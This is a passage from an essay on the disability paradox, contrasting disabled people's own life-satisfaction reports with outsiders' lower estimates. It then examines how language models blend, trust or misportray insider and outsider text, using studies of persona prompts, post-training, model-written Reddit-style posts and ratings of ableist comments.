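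The mere-difference view, as Campbell and Stramondo understand it, doesn't predict that disabled people will be as satisfied as everyone else, so the lower average satisfaction in the British statistics doesn't refute it. Crawley (2022) notes in *What is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* that Tom Shakespeare, whose statement of the parity claim opened the discussion of the paradox, has also written that disability "makes it harder to have a good life". The two statements are compatible if many disabled people overcome the difficulty. But if the second is true, it is risky to infer from high ratings that a disability hasn't disadvantaged the person.

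### Whether disabled people have the goods of life

One way to answer Brock is to set satisfaction aside and check whether disabled people have the things that objective-list theories value. *Disability and the Goods of Life* (Campbell, Nyholm and Walter, 2021) considers how far happiness, rewarding relationships, knowledge and achievement are available to people with sensory, mobility, intellectual and social disabilities, and argues that these disabilities are in principle compatible with all four goods. If that is right, the paradox largely disappears, because high satisfaction among people who have friends, knowledge and achievements isn't surprising and needn't be explained as self-deception.

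The argument assumes that people can obtain each good in more than one way. A deaf person can't hear a symphony and a blind person can't see a sunset, but both can have rich aesthetic experience through their other senses. Autistic people may make friends in unusual ways without the friendships being any shallower. The argument is easier to make when a good is described broadly, because blind people have many ways to obtain the good if it is "aesthetic experience" but none if it is "seeing beautiful things". Nobody has a principled rule for how broad the description should be.

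Having fewer routes to a good can also make it less secure. A music lover who goes deaf can still enjoy painting if she can see, but she loses far more if she is already blind. The philosopher Jeff McMahan concluded that because having many disabilities at once is bad, each must be bad by itself. That doesn't follow if people have more than enough routes to a good, because losing one could then do little harm even though losing nearly all of them would be disastrous.

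Achievement is the most disputed of the four goods. Campbell, Nyholm and Walter measure how great an achievement is by the effort it takes. This favours disabled people, because the same task often takes them more effort. Dunkle (2024), in *Disability and Achievement*, objects that this trivialises achievement, though Dunkle's own account also implies that many disabilities don't restrict access to achievement.

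Being compatible in principle with a good life is a low standard, and the essay doesn't show how many disabled people actually obtain these goods. Testimony can help, because much of it isn't about feelings. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed, needed repositioning every twenty minutes and could eat only puréed food. She also ran a psychotherapy practice, owned her home, sat on boards, had a lover, made art with her mouth and took her blender to restaurants. She may have chosen the best details, but a listener can check whether she ran a practice without trusting her account of how satisfied she was. An objective-list theorist should count most of what she lists towards a good life.

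### Which question people with ALS answer

Insiders may give sincere and accurate answers, but to a different question from the one researchers think they asked. Pols and Limburg concluded this after interviewing eleven people in the Netherlands with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) about feeding tubes, which some patients need when they can no longer swallow safely. ALS progressively paralyses the muscles and kills half of patients within three years of diagnosis. They also drew on a colleague's interviews and observations of 28 other patients.

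Pols and Limburg found that patients with ALS mentioned the good things they still had. Mrs Ralphs, who could no longer get out of bed, described the birthday party her children had given her and said her mind was clear. She didn't weigh the party against her paralysis or compare her life with what it would have been without ALS. According to Pols and Limburg, disability had become a given for people like her, and life with it could still go well or badly. Nausea and fatigue still mattered, because they stopped patients from enjoying anything. Pols and Limburg therefore reject Albrecht and Devlieger's idea that people reach a good quality of life by balancing positives and negatives.

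Here the person considers different things when choosing a score, whereas scale recalibration changes what a given score means. A healthy person who imagines ALS puts the paralysis first, while Mrs Ralphs left it out.

Patients' changed preferences can reflect real changes in their circumstances, even when they sound at first like sour grapes. Piet had once said that he wouldn't want to go on living if he needed a feeding tube. He hadn't wanted a wheelchair either, but now he asked his wife to push him in one so that they could go out together. Mrs Geerts explained that people start to hate cycling once they can hardly get on or off the bicycle, and that they then stop feeling the need for it. Cycling with weak muscles is unpleasant, so someone who comes to dislike it has noticed something true. Mr Jansen resisted a feeding tube until he nearly choked to death in front of his family, and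 then began to look forward to having one. His values needn't have changed, because the tube now solved a problem he hadn't had before.

Others didn't change their minds about the feeding tube. Harry couldn't accept a piece of plastic sticking out of his body, while Jenita dismissed the matter. The tube made daily life worse for James, who depended on nurses with erratic schedules to change his feeding bags. So patients weren't simply describing whatever happened to them in cheerful terms.

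The study is small, and it is better evidence of how people talk in interviews than of how they choose a number on a questionnaire. Pols and Limburg probably also go too far in suggesting that people leave their disability out when they assess their lives. Lucas found that life satisfaction falls and stays low after people become disabled, which wouldn't happen if they always left it out. But the lung patients' low ratings of their own disease fit the account well. On that account, patients normally leave the disease out when they rate their lives, and the one-sentence description may have made them consider it.

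Patients may not be the ones who misunderstand the question. The British survey asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, not how much better those lives would be without their disabilities. Nondisabled people presumably also take their limits for granted, and don't subtract points because they will never be rich or play the violin. If so, both groups answer the question in the same way, and outsiders misunderstand the answers when they read a rating of a life as a rating of a disability.

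### What outsiders can learn without the experience

Even outsiders who trust the reports may be unable to understand them fully. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they can't learn in any other way, and also change what they care about. Paul's main examples include having a child and gaining or losing a sense. The usual advice for choosing under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Paul argues that people facing a transformative experience can't assign the outcome a value by imagining it, because they don't know what it would be like.

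Paul doubts that relying on other people's reports solves the problem, because an average may not apply to the person making the choice, and someone who decides by statistics alone has stopped consulting their own view of how they want to live. Both points matter to a patient deciding whether to have an operation, but much less to an outsider who only has to estimate how satisfied blind people are on average. The outsider can make that estimate without knowing what blindness is like, just as an economist can know what farmers earn without having farmed.

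In *Moral Imagination, Disability and Embodiment*, Catriona Mackenzie and Jackie Leach Scully (2007) explain why trying to imagine being disabled can do harm. Moral philosophers often recommend putting oneself in another person's place, but Mackenzie and Scully reply that people imagine with the bodies and habits they have. A sighted woman who imagines being blind pictures herself as a sighted person who has lost her way, and she keeps a sighted person's ideas about what a good life requires. The blindfolded students made this mistake when they attributed their own fear and confusion to blind people. Mackenzie and Scully think imagination can widen people's sympathies but can't give them another person's point of view. They want outsiders to acknowledge that their own bodies shape their judgments of other people's quality of life.

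Stramondo (2023), in *Bioethics and the Power Asymmetry Contextualizing Experience*, discusses what Nelson and colleagues call the paradox of experience, which is that living with a condition can be both an asset and a liability in debates about it. Experience gives people knowledge that others can't easily get, but it can also bias them. Nondisabled people can be biased just as much by their experience of life without disability. A hearing man who insists that he would have been miserable if born deaf is no better placed to know than Anita is.

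A self-report can easily convey that a life goes well, since a number is enough for that. It can also convey much of the reason. One doctor told Pols and Limburg about a painter with ALS who by then could draw only dots. He had a few hours a day when he wasn't exhausted, and eating took up those hours until a feeding tube freed them for drawing. Readers who have never seen a feeding tube can follow that explanation. It is much harder to convey what it is like to draw those dots with that body, and if Paul is right, some of it can't be conveyed at all.

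People who can't imagine how a life could be good find it hard to believe that it is, even though their failure to imagine it is no evidence against it. Walsh and Ayton's students needed only the average of the patients' reports to predict how such patients feel, but students who could also picture the machine gave that average less weight.

### Self-reports as a standard of accuracy

Everyone in this dispute can accept self-reports as the standard for how blind people rate their lives. The right answer is the average of what blind people say, even if all of them are deluded, and an estimate that misses this average is wrong on any theory of well-being. The dispute is over whether self-reports also show how well blind people's lives go.

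A follower of Elster would say that average ratings can't show how well disabled people's lives are going until researchers know how those people came to be content. The same doubt applies to nondisabled people's ratings. Nussbaum and Brock would consider satisfaction together with facts about relationships, achievement and control over one's life. But even if a good life requires more than satisfaction, the healthy people in the dialysis study were still wrong to predict that patients would be in bad moods.

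Goering and Barnes treat self-reports, including those from people who hate their disabilities, as the standard unless someone has specific evidence against them. Marsh would limit this to claims about a person's actual life, which would include insiders' ratings but exclude their comparisons with lives they never had. If Campbell and Stramondo are right about how much the effects of disability vary, an estimate should get the spread right as well as the average, including the share of people who are doing badly.

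Pols and Limburg's findings matter more for how the question is worded than for which standard is chosen. An outsider asked "How good is life with ALS?" will think about ALS, while patients asked about their lives think about what they enjoy. For a fair comparison, outsiders should estimate how satisfied people with ALS would say they are with their lives.

Sceptics who treat outsiders' estimates as the better guide to well-being have to claim that errors in insiders' reports account for more than half of the gap between the two. In the dialysis study, patients' recorded mood was 0.70 and healthy people imagined a mood of −0.38, so the outsiders would be closer to the truth only if the patients' real average mood were below the midpoint of 0.16.

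## What a model could learn from insider and outsider text together

Survey researchers know whether an answer came from a patient or a doctor, but most pretraining text has no such label. A web page about life after a spinal cord injury could be by a wheelchair user, a surgeon, a patient's sister or a novelist, and the topic alone doesn't show which. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the page as its author wrote it. If the author was a surgeon who thinks paralysis ruins lives, the model does best by predicting that opinion, even though a wheelchair user is better placed to judge.

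### A blend of two groups

Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders wrote 90% of the text about life with some disability and rate that life at 4 out of 10 on average, while insiders wrote the other 10% and rate it at 7. A question that gives no hint of who is speaking could continue as either kind of text. Let q be the probability that a model gives to the insiders' kind of answer. The average prediction error, which pretraining tries to reduce, is then

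error = −0.1 ln q − 0.9 ln(1 − q)

This is smallest when q = 0.1. A model that gave insiders more weight because they know more would predict the text less well, and training would push it back. Its average answer is therefore a blend in proportion to who wrote the text:

M = 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.3

Suppose the question contains a first-person cue, such as "since my injury", which is nine times as likely in insiders' text as in outsiders'. Without the cue, the odds were nine to one that an outsider was writing, so the cue makes the two sources equally probable. The blended estimate rises to 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.5. Other wordings move it closer to 7 or to 4.

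| Wording of the question | Probability that an insider is writing | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical phrase, nine times as likely in outsiders' text | 0.01 | 4.04 |
| No cue | 0.10 | 4.3 |
| One first-person cue | 0.50 | 5.5 |
| Two independent first-person cues | 0.90 | 6.7 |

All four answers come from the same model with the same training. One researcher could report that it repeats outsiders' prejudice and another that it has learned from insiders, simply because they asked the question differently.

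For a pure blend, the correction index equals the probability in the middle column, because M lies that fraction of the way from O to I. A probability can't exceed 1, so if a model overshoots the insiders, something other than blending must be the cause.

The blend is an average over many answers. If every outsider would say 4 and every insider 7, the model would answer 4 nine times out of ten and 7 the rest of the time, so its answers would average 4.3 although no single answer would be 4.3. Researchers who set the model to give only its most probable answer would get 4 until the cues favoured insiders, and then 7. To measure the blend, they have to sample many answers or read the probabilities directly.

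The example also assumes that insiders' text matches what insiders say in surveys, but it may not. Bombieri and colleagues found a good deal of distress in disabled people's Reddit posts, and people may be more likely to post when something has gone wrong. If insiders' text averages 5 while insiders in surveys average 7, the first-person cue raises the blend only to 4.5, and the correction index is 0.17 even though the model gives insiders' text half the weight.

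A persona prompt may also be a weaker cue for insider text than it seems. Blind people seldom begin a post with "Imagine you are a person with blindness". People who write that are usually sighted, and so are most of those who respond by imagining it.

### Whether prediction filters out mistakes

The blend may be too pessimistic, because models often answer correctly on subjects where the web is full of wrong answers. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether prediction by itself favours the truth by training small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these proportions would split its probability equally between the two solutions.

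When the wrong solutions contained random mistakes, the largest of the main models gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, and the smaller ones gave it about half. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, every model gave the correct one less than half, between 43.5% and 48.8%. Most of the shortfall from 50% disappeared when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length.

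Outsiders' mistakes about disability look more like the consistent rule, since the healthy people in the dialysis study tended to err in the same direction. The comparison is loose, though, because Krestnikov's models were tiny by current standards and the correct and false solutions were equally common. One consistent false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, did lose to the correct answer, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that training alone will discard outsiders' opinions.

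*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows that models have an internal signal for truth, but that it tracks agreement with most of the training examples. If outsiders wrote most of the text about a disability, the signal would favour their claims.

The paradox also sounds false to most people, which could lead a model to reject it. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether models judge claims by whether they are true or by whether they sound true. The researchers gave a model examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. During pretraining, the model switched back and forth between judging by truth and judging by how true a claim sounded, with no steady improvement. "Most people with locked-in syndrome say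 they are happy" is a similarly surprising claim, so a model might well accept it at one point in training and reject it at another.

### Learning which sources to trust

A model could do better than the blend if it learned that some kinds of source are more reliable and then absorbed more from them. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed that this can happen in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and trained a model on questions and answers about those people. The training text also included statements of who each alias was, each beginning with one of two random strings of letters that acted as the name of a source. Statements from one source always agreed with the questions and answers, and those from the other never did.

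In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on statements about new aliases, without questions and answers that could show which source was right. When they asked about the new aliases, the model relied more on statements from the source that had been reliable before. The effect was small but clear, and it was stronger in larger models. It disappeared when the researchers made the labels uninformative in the first stage.

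In this experiment, a source is reliable if its statements help to predict other text. That is a fair stand-in for accuracy on most subjects, but it may not be on disability. A doctor's gloomy description helps to predict what other doctors, journalists and novelists write, and together they may write far more than insiders do. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could treat common misunderstandings as reliable because so much other text seems to support them.

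*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that truthful authors tend to write alike, for example in a formal style, and that a model groups them into a "truthful persona". Training the model Alpaca on true answers to some questions raised its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. Since the training answers contained almost no information about the test questions, the model had apparently become more truthful in general.

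Joshi and colleagues then trained small models on arithmetic written by simulated authors. In one version, some authors got nearly every operation right and others got nearly every one wrong. The model could predict how an author would handle an operation that author had not used in the training data. In the other version, each author got only some operations right, with little overlap between authors, and the model's predictions for new operations followed no clear pattern.

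Insiders resemble the authors in the second version. A blind woman is well placed to judge life with blindness but not life on dialysis, and her blog may look nothing like a dialysis patient's. Medical textbooks share a formal style and are right about most things, so a model that relied on the truthful persona might favor a textbook over her blog even on life with blindness, the one subject where the blog is better. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how models handle good and bad sources, treats Reddit as the unreliable source when it appears beside Wikipedia or the *New York Times*. This is sensible in general, but many insiders write on Reddit.

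Both 2023 experiments used artificial data or models that are now very old. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, came closer to real training. They taught false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, using 40,000 invented documents per fact, including news articles and academic papers. To test whether apparent credibility mattered, they rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none. The model learned the false fact about equally well each time. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced its belief on some tests, but this also made many of the documents more generic.

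This is evidence against a strong effect of credible-looking sources, which is encouraging for plainly written testimony. But the new documents in each test all supported the same claim, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a professor and a patient contradict each other, which is the case that matters for disability.

Other research shows that models do learn the reputations of well-known sources. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that process both images and text judged news articles partly by which outlet had published them. Telling the models to consider only the evidence in the article removed 89% of this effect. Disabled writers seldom publish under the name of a well-known outlet, though, so a model would have to infer from the text that the author is an insider.

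A model that trusts a source on one subject may not trust it on another. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, invented a village where two men forecast the level of a river. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, trusted the better forecaster's new predictions more. Five also trusted him more when he gave natural causes for local events, such as a summer fever, but hardly any more when he blamed spirits.

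In another of Guan's experiments, models rated vague New Age statements as more credible from a spiritual leader than from a physicist, while people did the opposite. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, most models preferred the physicist, although the new statements were just as meaningless. This tendency to match speakers to vocabulary could help insiders if models treat a disabled person as the right speaker on what a disabled life is like. But a question about "health-related quality of life in paraplegia" uses a doctor's vocabulary, so models might favor the doctor instead.

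Models make imperfect use of a source's track record when a prompt provides it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that they follow a source's answer more often when the prompt says the source has been more accurate in the past. Yet in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a predictor's answer to a multiple-choice question even when the prompt put the predictor's accuracy at 25%, no better than guessing, or at zero. These experiments tested how models respond to prompts, and a model could handle sources differently during training.

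### Reciting the paradox and using it

A model could also memorize the research without learning whom to trust. Albrecht and Devlieger's study is so well known that any large model has probably been trained on many summaries of it. If asked whether disabled people are happier than others expect, such a model can say yes and name the study from memory. To test whether it also applies the finding, researchers need a task that doesn't mention the paradox. For example, they could describe ten neighbours, one of whom has used a wheelchair for twelve years, and ask how satisfied each is likely to be with life.

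Models have often failed to apply concepts they can define. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but even when they had given a correct definition, they failed about 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example. On yes-or-no questions that tested whether they could recognise examples, they were wrong roughly 27% of the time, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where random guessing scores 1. All seven models are now old, and current ones may do much better.

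A gap of this kind also appears when models predict people's behaviour. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested small open models on short stories. Llama-3.1-8B identified what a character knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted what the character would do only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%, so the model was consistently applying the wrong idea. Reminding it of the character's state of mind raised its score to 63.2%. If the same happens with disability, adding a sentence about the paradox to the prompt should raise the correction index a good deal, even though it adds no information that is new to the model.

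Models' treatment of disabled people also shows signs of the gap. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) cites earlier work in which ChatGPT stressed the value of diversity while describing autism as a deficit. It also describes an experiment with two CVs, identical except that one mentioned disability. ChatGPT often added glowing comments to that one while playing down the candidate's experience. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025), models showed little social bias when answering direct questions, but clear differences between groups when making decisions as characters with various backgrounds.

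Slocum and colleagues found that the gap can close, and their results suggest that varied training documents help. After training on documents that falsely described baking cakes at 450°F, their model used that temperature in code for a smart oven and allowed for it in rough estimates of a bakery's maintenance costs. They then varied how many different kinds of document taught the claim, while keeping the total at 40,000. Variety had a large effect on whether the model used the claim elsewhere, but little effect on its answers to direct questions.

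If this carries over to pretraining, a model would learn different things from testimony and research. Papers on the paradox mostly restate one finding in similar words, which may be enough for a model to recite it. Insiders describe good lives in passing, in posts about holidays, broken lifts and arguments with their children, and that kind of variety led Slocum's model to use a fact. But the false documents were also clear and consistent about the fact the model learned from them, whereas insiders disagree with one another and seldom state a general conclusion.

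Research on outsiders' mistakes could teach a model to repeat them. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and a Qwen model abstracts of papers on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The stronger the bias a paper reported, the more the models showed it in their own choices between gambles, even though the papers described it as a bias. An article on the disability paradox likewise repeats outsiders' gloomy views of life with a disability, and a model might learn those views along with the criticism of them. However, the prompt in the study told the models to use only the information provided, which strongly encouraged them to copy it.

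A model that answers by recalling the research may repeat its exaggerations. If it had learned the claim of parity between disabled and non-disabled people, it might estimate the British average for disabled people as 7.6, the figure for non-disabled people, instead of 6.5. If outsiders expected 5.6, the model's correction index would be (7.6 − 5.6) / (6.5 − 5.6) = 2.2. Recall can therefore push the index above 1, the highest value that blending insider and outsider answers can produce.

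### What post-training changes

Post-training can then shift whatever estimate a model took from its pretraining text. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how it affects predictions of human behaviour. They collected transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and checked how much probability each model gave to the responses people chose. Base models from three families nearly always predicted these responses better than the assistants built from them.

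The average loss was small: 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But in the Qwen family the loss grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, while the base models kept improving. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference to how well it predicted that person's responses. This is a reason for caution about persona prompts, although the correction index depends only on a group's average, which a prompt could improve without helping to predict individuals.

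Post-training doesn't always have this effect. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model trained further on people's responses in experiments. It predicted behaviour better than the model it was built from, even in experiments outside its training data. An assistant trained on insiders' survey answers might improve in a similar way, but most developers train for helpfulness.

The finding doesn't show whether post-training would raise or lower an estimate of disabled people's satisfaction, but Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) offer a clue in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted people's decisions in games. In games of several rounds, where people bluff and retaliate, the base model predicted better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained one in 22. In one-round games, the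 post-trained models won about four times as often as they lost, and they were also better at predicting choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves predictions towards how people ought to behave, which helps only when people do behave that way.

The approved way to talk about disability is respectful and hopeful, so post-training probably raises a model's estimates of disabled people's well-being. That would correct a model that had learned outsiders' pessimism, but it could also push the estimates above what insiders report. Post-training might explain the cheerful posts that Bombieri and colleagues collected, but they did not test the base models, so the cheerfulness could have come from pretraining. Post-training could also lower estimates in some settings, such as when developers teach a model to answer medical questions by listing risks and complications.

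### What each route predicts

The table gives the correction index each route would produce alone, for a disability where outsiders underrate insiders' quality of life. The "passing detail" column refers to tasks like the one about the ten neighbours.

| Route | Neutral question | Effect of a first-person cue | Disability as a passing detail | Can the index exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blending text in proportion | Low | Large rise | Low without an insider's voice | No |
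| Trusting insiders | High | Small rise | High | No |
| Trusting formal or expert sources | Near 0 | Small rise | Near 0 | No |
| Reciting research | High for well-studied conditions | Little change | Low | Yes |
| Post-training for approved answers | High for most conditions | Little change | Uncertain | Yes |

These predictions follow from the arguments above, but real models will probably mix the routes. A high score on a neutral question is the least informative result, because three of the five routes produce it. Changing the task distinguishes two of them, since a model that only recites the paradox should do much worse when the wheelchair is one detail among many. Comparing an assistant with its base model, using the same wording for both, can show whether post-training produced the high estimate.

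The test would also work better with a less famous condition. Any large model has probably seen summaries of the research on spinal cord injury, so a high estimate for that condition could come from recall. A model couldn't recall a survey result for a rare disease whose patients write a lot online but whom researchers have hardly studied. Researchers would have to survey those patients themselves after the model's training had ended. If the model came close to the patients' average rating of their own lives without also overrating other people's lives, it probably learned this from what patients wrote. It could still have reached the figure by assuming that every disability is like the famous ones, so the test would work best with a disease whose patients rate their lives unusually high or low.

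## Studies comparing models' words with disabled people's own

Researchers can ask a model to write as a disabled person, or to judge a remark about disability, and compare the result with what disabled people write or how they judge the same remark. Because these studies don't ask the model for a numerical estimate, they can't supply the M in the correction index, but they can show whose account of disability a model tends to give.

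### Blind people, sighted imitators and four models

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared three sets of answers to the same questions. Members of a group answered for themselves, non-members answered as they thought a member would, and models answered after being told to speak from a member's perspective. The researchers recruited 3,200 Americans online, 100 members and 100 non-members for each of 16 identities. The identities included two disabilities, impaired vision and attention deficit disorder (ADD or ADHD).

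The researchers ran four models in July and August 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B. Each model answered every question 100 times for each identity. One question was what it is like to be a person with that identity in American society today. For the disability groups, the researchers added questions about immigration and climate change because disabled and nondisabled people's survey answers differed most on those topics.

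There is no single right way to measure how alike two paragraphs are, so Wang and colleagues used six. Two measures counted the words and pairs of neighbouring words that answers shared. Another two used Sentence-BERT, a program that turns passages into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. Each of these two methods gave the model's average distance from all of a group's answers and its distance from the closest one. The last two measures compared the average and the spread of scores from 1 to 5. For the question about the identity, the score recorded how challenging the answer made life sound.

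Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for the question about the identity and 48 for the two political topics. For impaired vision, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 and 27 of the 48. The rest favoured insiders or showed no clear difference. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", though a blind person would presumably give their opinions on immigration without referring to their sight.

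The result for ADHD was different. Wang and colleagues do not include people with ADHD among the groups whose portrayals mostly resembled outsiders' imitations, such as non-binary people and, on the political topics, women and Generation Z. They suspect that the problem is worst for groups that other people write about a great deal, such as blind people. People with ADHD may write more of the text about ADHD themselves, which would fit the argument that models blend insider and outsider text in proportion. Alternatively, insiders and outsiders may have written much the same things about ADHD, so that no model could be clearly closer to either. For many of the 16 identities, the two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

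The 18 out of 24 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 24 comparisons are not independent. They all use the same 200 human answers, measured in six ways. Sighted and visually impaired participants may also have had different conditions in mind. The study counted colour-blind people as having impaired vision, and they have few daily obstacles to report. A sighted person asked to imagine impaired vision probably thinks of blindness. If many of the visually impaired participants were colour-blind, even a model's accurate description of blindness would resemble the sighted participants' answers more than theirs.

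The models' answers could have resembled outsiders' imitations because both were bland. Nearly all the models' answers were less varied than people's, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only three of the five possible scores across 100 answers. Outsiders have no experience of blindness to draw on, so their imitations may also have been rather alike, and a bland answer will usually be closer to other bland answers than to 100 different life stories. In that case, the models shared outsiders' vagueness, which is a different fault from sharing their beliefs about blindness.

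Some outsiders may have used ChatGPT to write their imitations. One of the researchers read eight sets of answers, none from the disability groups, and judged that 8 of the 100 people imitating women had probably used a model, but none of the 100 women had. If any outsiders imitating blind people did the same, the outsiders' answers would have looked more like the models' answers.

These objections weaken the finding but don't eliminate it, because the lean towards outsiders appeared on most measures and on topics that have little to do with eyesight. A further test suggests that the wording of the prompt matters. When the researchers replaced the label "Black woman" or "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the models' answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants. Authors' names often appear beside what they wrote, so a name may be a better cue to insiders' text than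 a label is. The same substitution can't be used for blind people, because names don't indicate blindness.

All four models are now very old. Wang and colleagues expected newer models to have the same problem if developers trained them in the same way, because the training text would still rarely identify its author. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It compared how well people and the model GPT-OSS 120B predicted men's and women's judgments. People made larger errors about the other sex, especially women predicting men, while the model's error was about the same for both. But models have plenty of training text written by both men and women, and predicting a judgment is easier than writing an accurate paragraph about what someone's life is like.

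### Cheerful posts and unhappy forums

Bombieri and colleagues compared posts written by language models with posts that disabled people had written for one another, unprompted by researchers. They took 1,250 posts from six Reddit forums: a general one for disabled people and one each for blindness, deafness, autism, cerebral palsy and depression. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B then wrote 1,080 posts, 360 each. Each prompt asked the model to introduce itself as a person with one of these conditions, or simply with a disability, and to do a task, such as sharing the day's emotions or asking the community a question.

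The researchers classified the posts with VADER, a program that adds up the positive and negative words in a text, with some adjustments, and scores it between −1 and +1. VADER classed 359 of GPT-4o-mini's 360 posts as positive. Gemini had the lowest share of positive posts among the three models, at 96%. VADER classed 53% of the real posts as negative.

A second program, which looked for signs of depression, found moderate signs in 26% of the Reddit posts and severe signs in 20%. It found none in GPT-4o-mini's posts, even though a sixth of them were supposed to come from a person with depression.

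The words "grateful", "proud", "journey" and "community" were also typical of the models' posts, while "pain", "doctor", "job" and "money" were typical of the disabled writers' posts. The models' posts mentioned difficulties, but usually as the first stage of a story that moved on to growth and then acceptance. In one, Gemini described loud noises and exhausting conversations before concluding, "My autism gives me unique perspectives and talents". Many of the disabled writers' posts ended with the problem unsolved.

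Some disabled people call this kind of story "inspiration porn", because it presents them mainly as a source of encouragement for everyone else. In *I wouldn't say offensive but*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) held 19 focus groups in which 56 disabled people asked an early chatbot for stories about disabled people working, travelling or seeing friends. The participants rarely found the answers plainly offensive, but they recognised inspiration porn and another familiar stereotype, in which a nondisabled person rescues a disabled one. Bombieri and colleagues had no disabled people assess their posts, so the earlier 2023 study supports their reading with disabled people's own judgments, which word counts can't provide.

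### Whether the forums speak for disabled people

The contrast between 96% and 53% would be evidence of idealisation if Reddit posts were a fair sample of how disabled people feel. The most obvious objection to the sample is that one of the six forums was for depression, where misery is to be expected, but that forum explains only a small part of the contrast. It supplied 204 of the 1,250 posts, and even if all of those were negative, about 44% of the remaining posts were negative too. A sixth of the models' prompts also specified depression, so its share was about the same in the prompts and the posts.

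A more serious objection is that people may post mainly when something has gone wrong. Bombieri and colleagues point out that the forums' descriptions don't present them as places to vent. But "vent", "advice" and "problem" are on their list of words typical of the real posts. Someone who read only these forums would expect disabled people's average life satisfaction to be well below the 6.5 out of 10 that the ONS found in Britain, because the posts, though genuine testimony, are mostly about bad days.

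The models were also asked to write introductions, but the researchers didn't limit the Reddit sample to introductions. People usually try to make a good impression when they introduce themselves to strangers, whether or not they are disabled. A fairer test would have compared the models' introductions with disabled people's own, or asked the models to write the kind of post that people write after a benefit claim has failed.

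Bombieri and colleagues had the same models write another 1,080 posts as "a person", with no disability mentioned, and nearly all of these were positive too. Most of the cheerfulness therefore has nothing to do with disability, by the test proposed earlier of checking whether a model also overrates nondisabled people's lives. The posts written as disabled people differed in their story of progress from hardship to acceptance, whereas those by "a person" mostly just described a pleasant day.

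All three models also wrote slightly sadder posts when they wrote as a disabled person, with fewer words associated with joy and more associated with sadness. Among the emotional words most typical of the disability posts, 39% of the associations were negative, compared with 21% for the posts by "a person". Careers, festivals and dinners were more typical of the posts that didn't mention disability.

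Part of this difference comes from the method. The list of emotional words typical of the disability posts includes "disability", "blindness", "palsy" and "depression", so a model could lower its score by naming the condition it had been told to have. Some of the difference may also be accurate, because disabled people report somewhat lower well-being on average. The models' omission of careers is harder to defend, since jobs came up often in the real posts, if only because people worried about losing or finding one.

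### Judging remarks about disability

The comparisons so far concern how models describe disabled lives, but a model that writes sugary posts could still identify what disabled people object to. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) tested this in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* with 200 comments, most of them from social media. They considered 175 of the comments ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people. They had 130 disabled people, 60 nondisabled people and four models rate the comments for toxicity and, separately, for ableism, each on a scale from 1 to 10.

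Insiders and outsiders gave these ratings on the same scale, so we can calculate the correction index from them. The index means something slightly different here, because the outsiders gave their own opinions rather than predicting the insiders'. The table gives the average ratings of the 175 ableist comments, with each model's index in brackets.

| Rater | Toxicity | Ableism |
|---|---|---|
| Nondisabled people | 6.01 (0) | 6.19 (0) |
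| Disabled people | 7.07 (1) | 7.15 (1) |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 (−0.7) | 5.49 (−0.7) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 (0.3) | 7.73 (1.6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 (0.5) | 8.23 (2.1) |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 (0.8) | 7.34 (1.2) |

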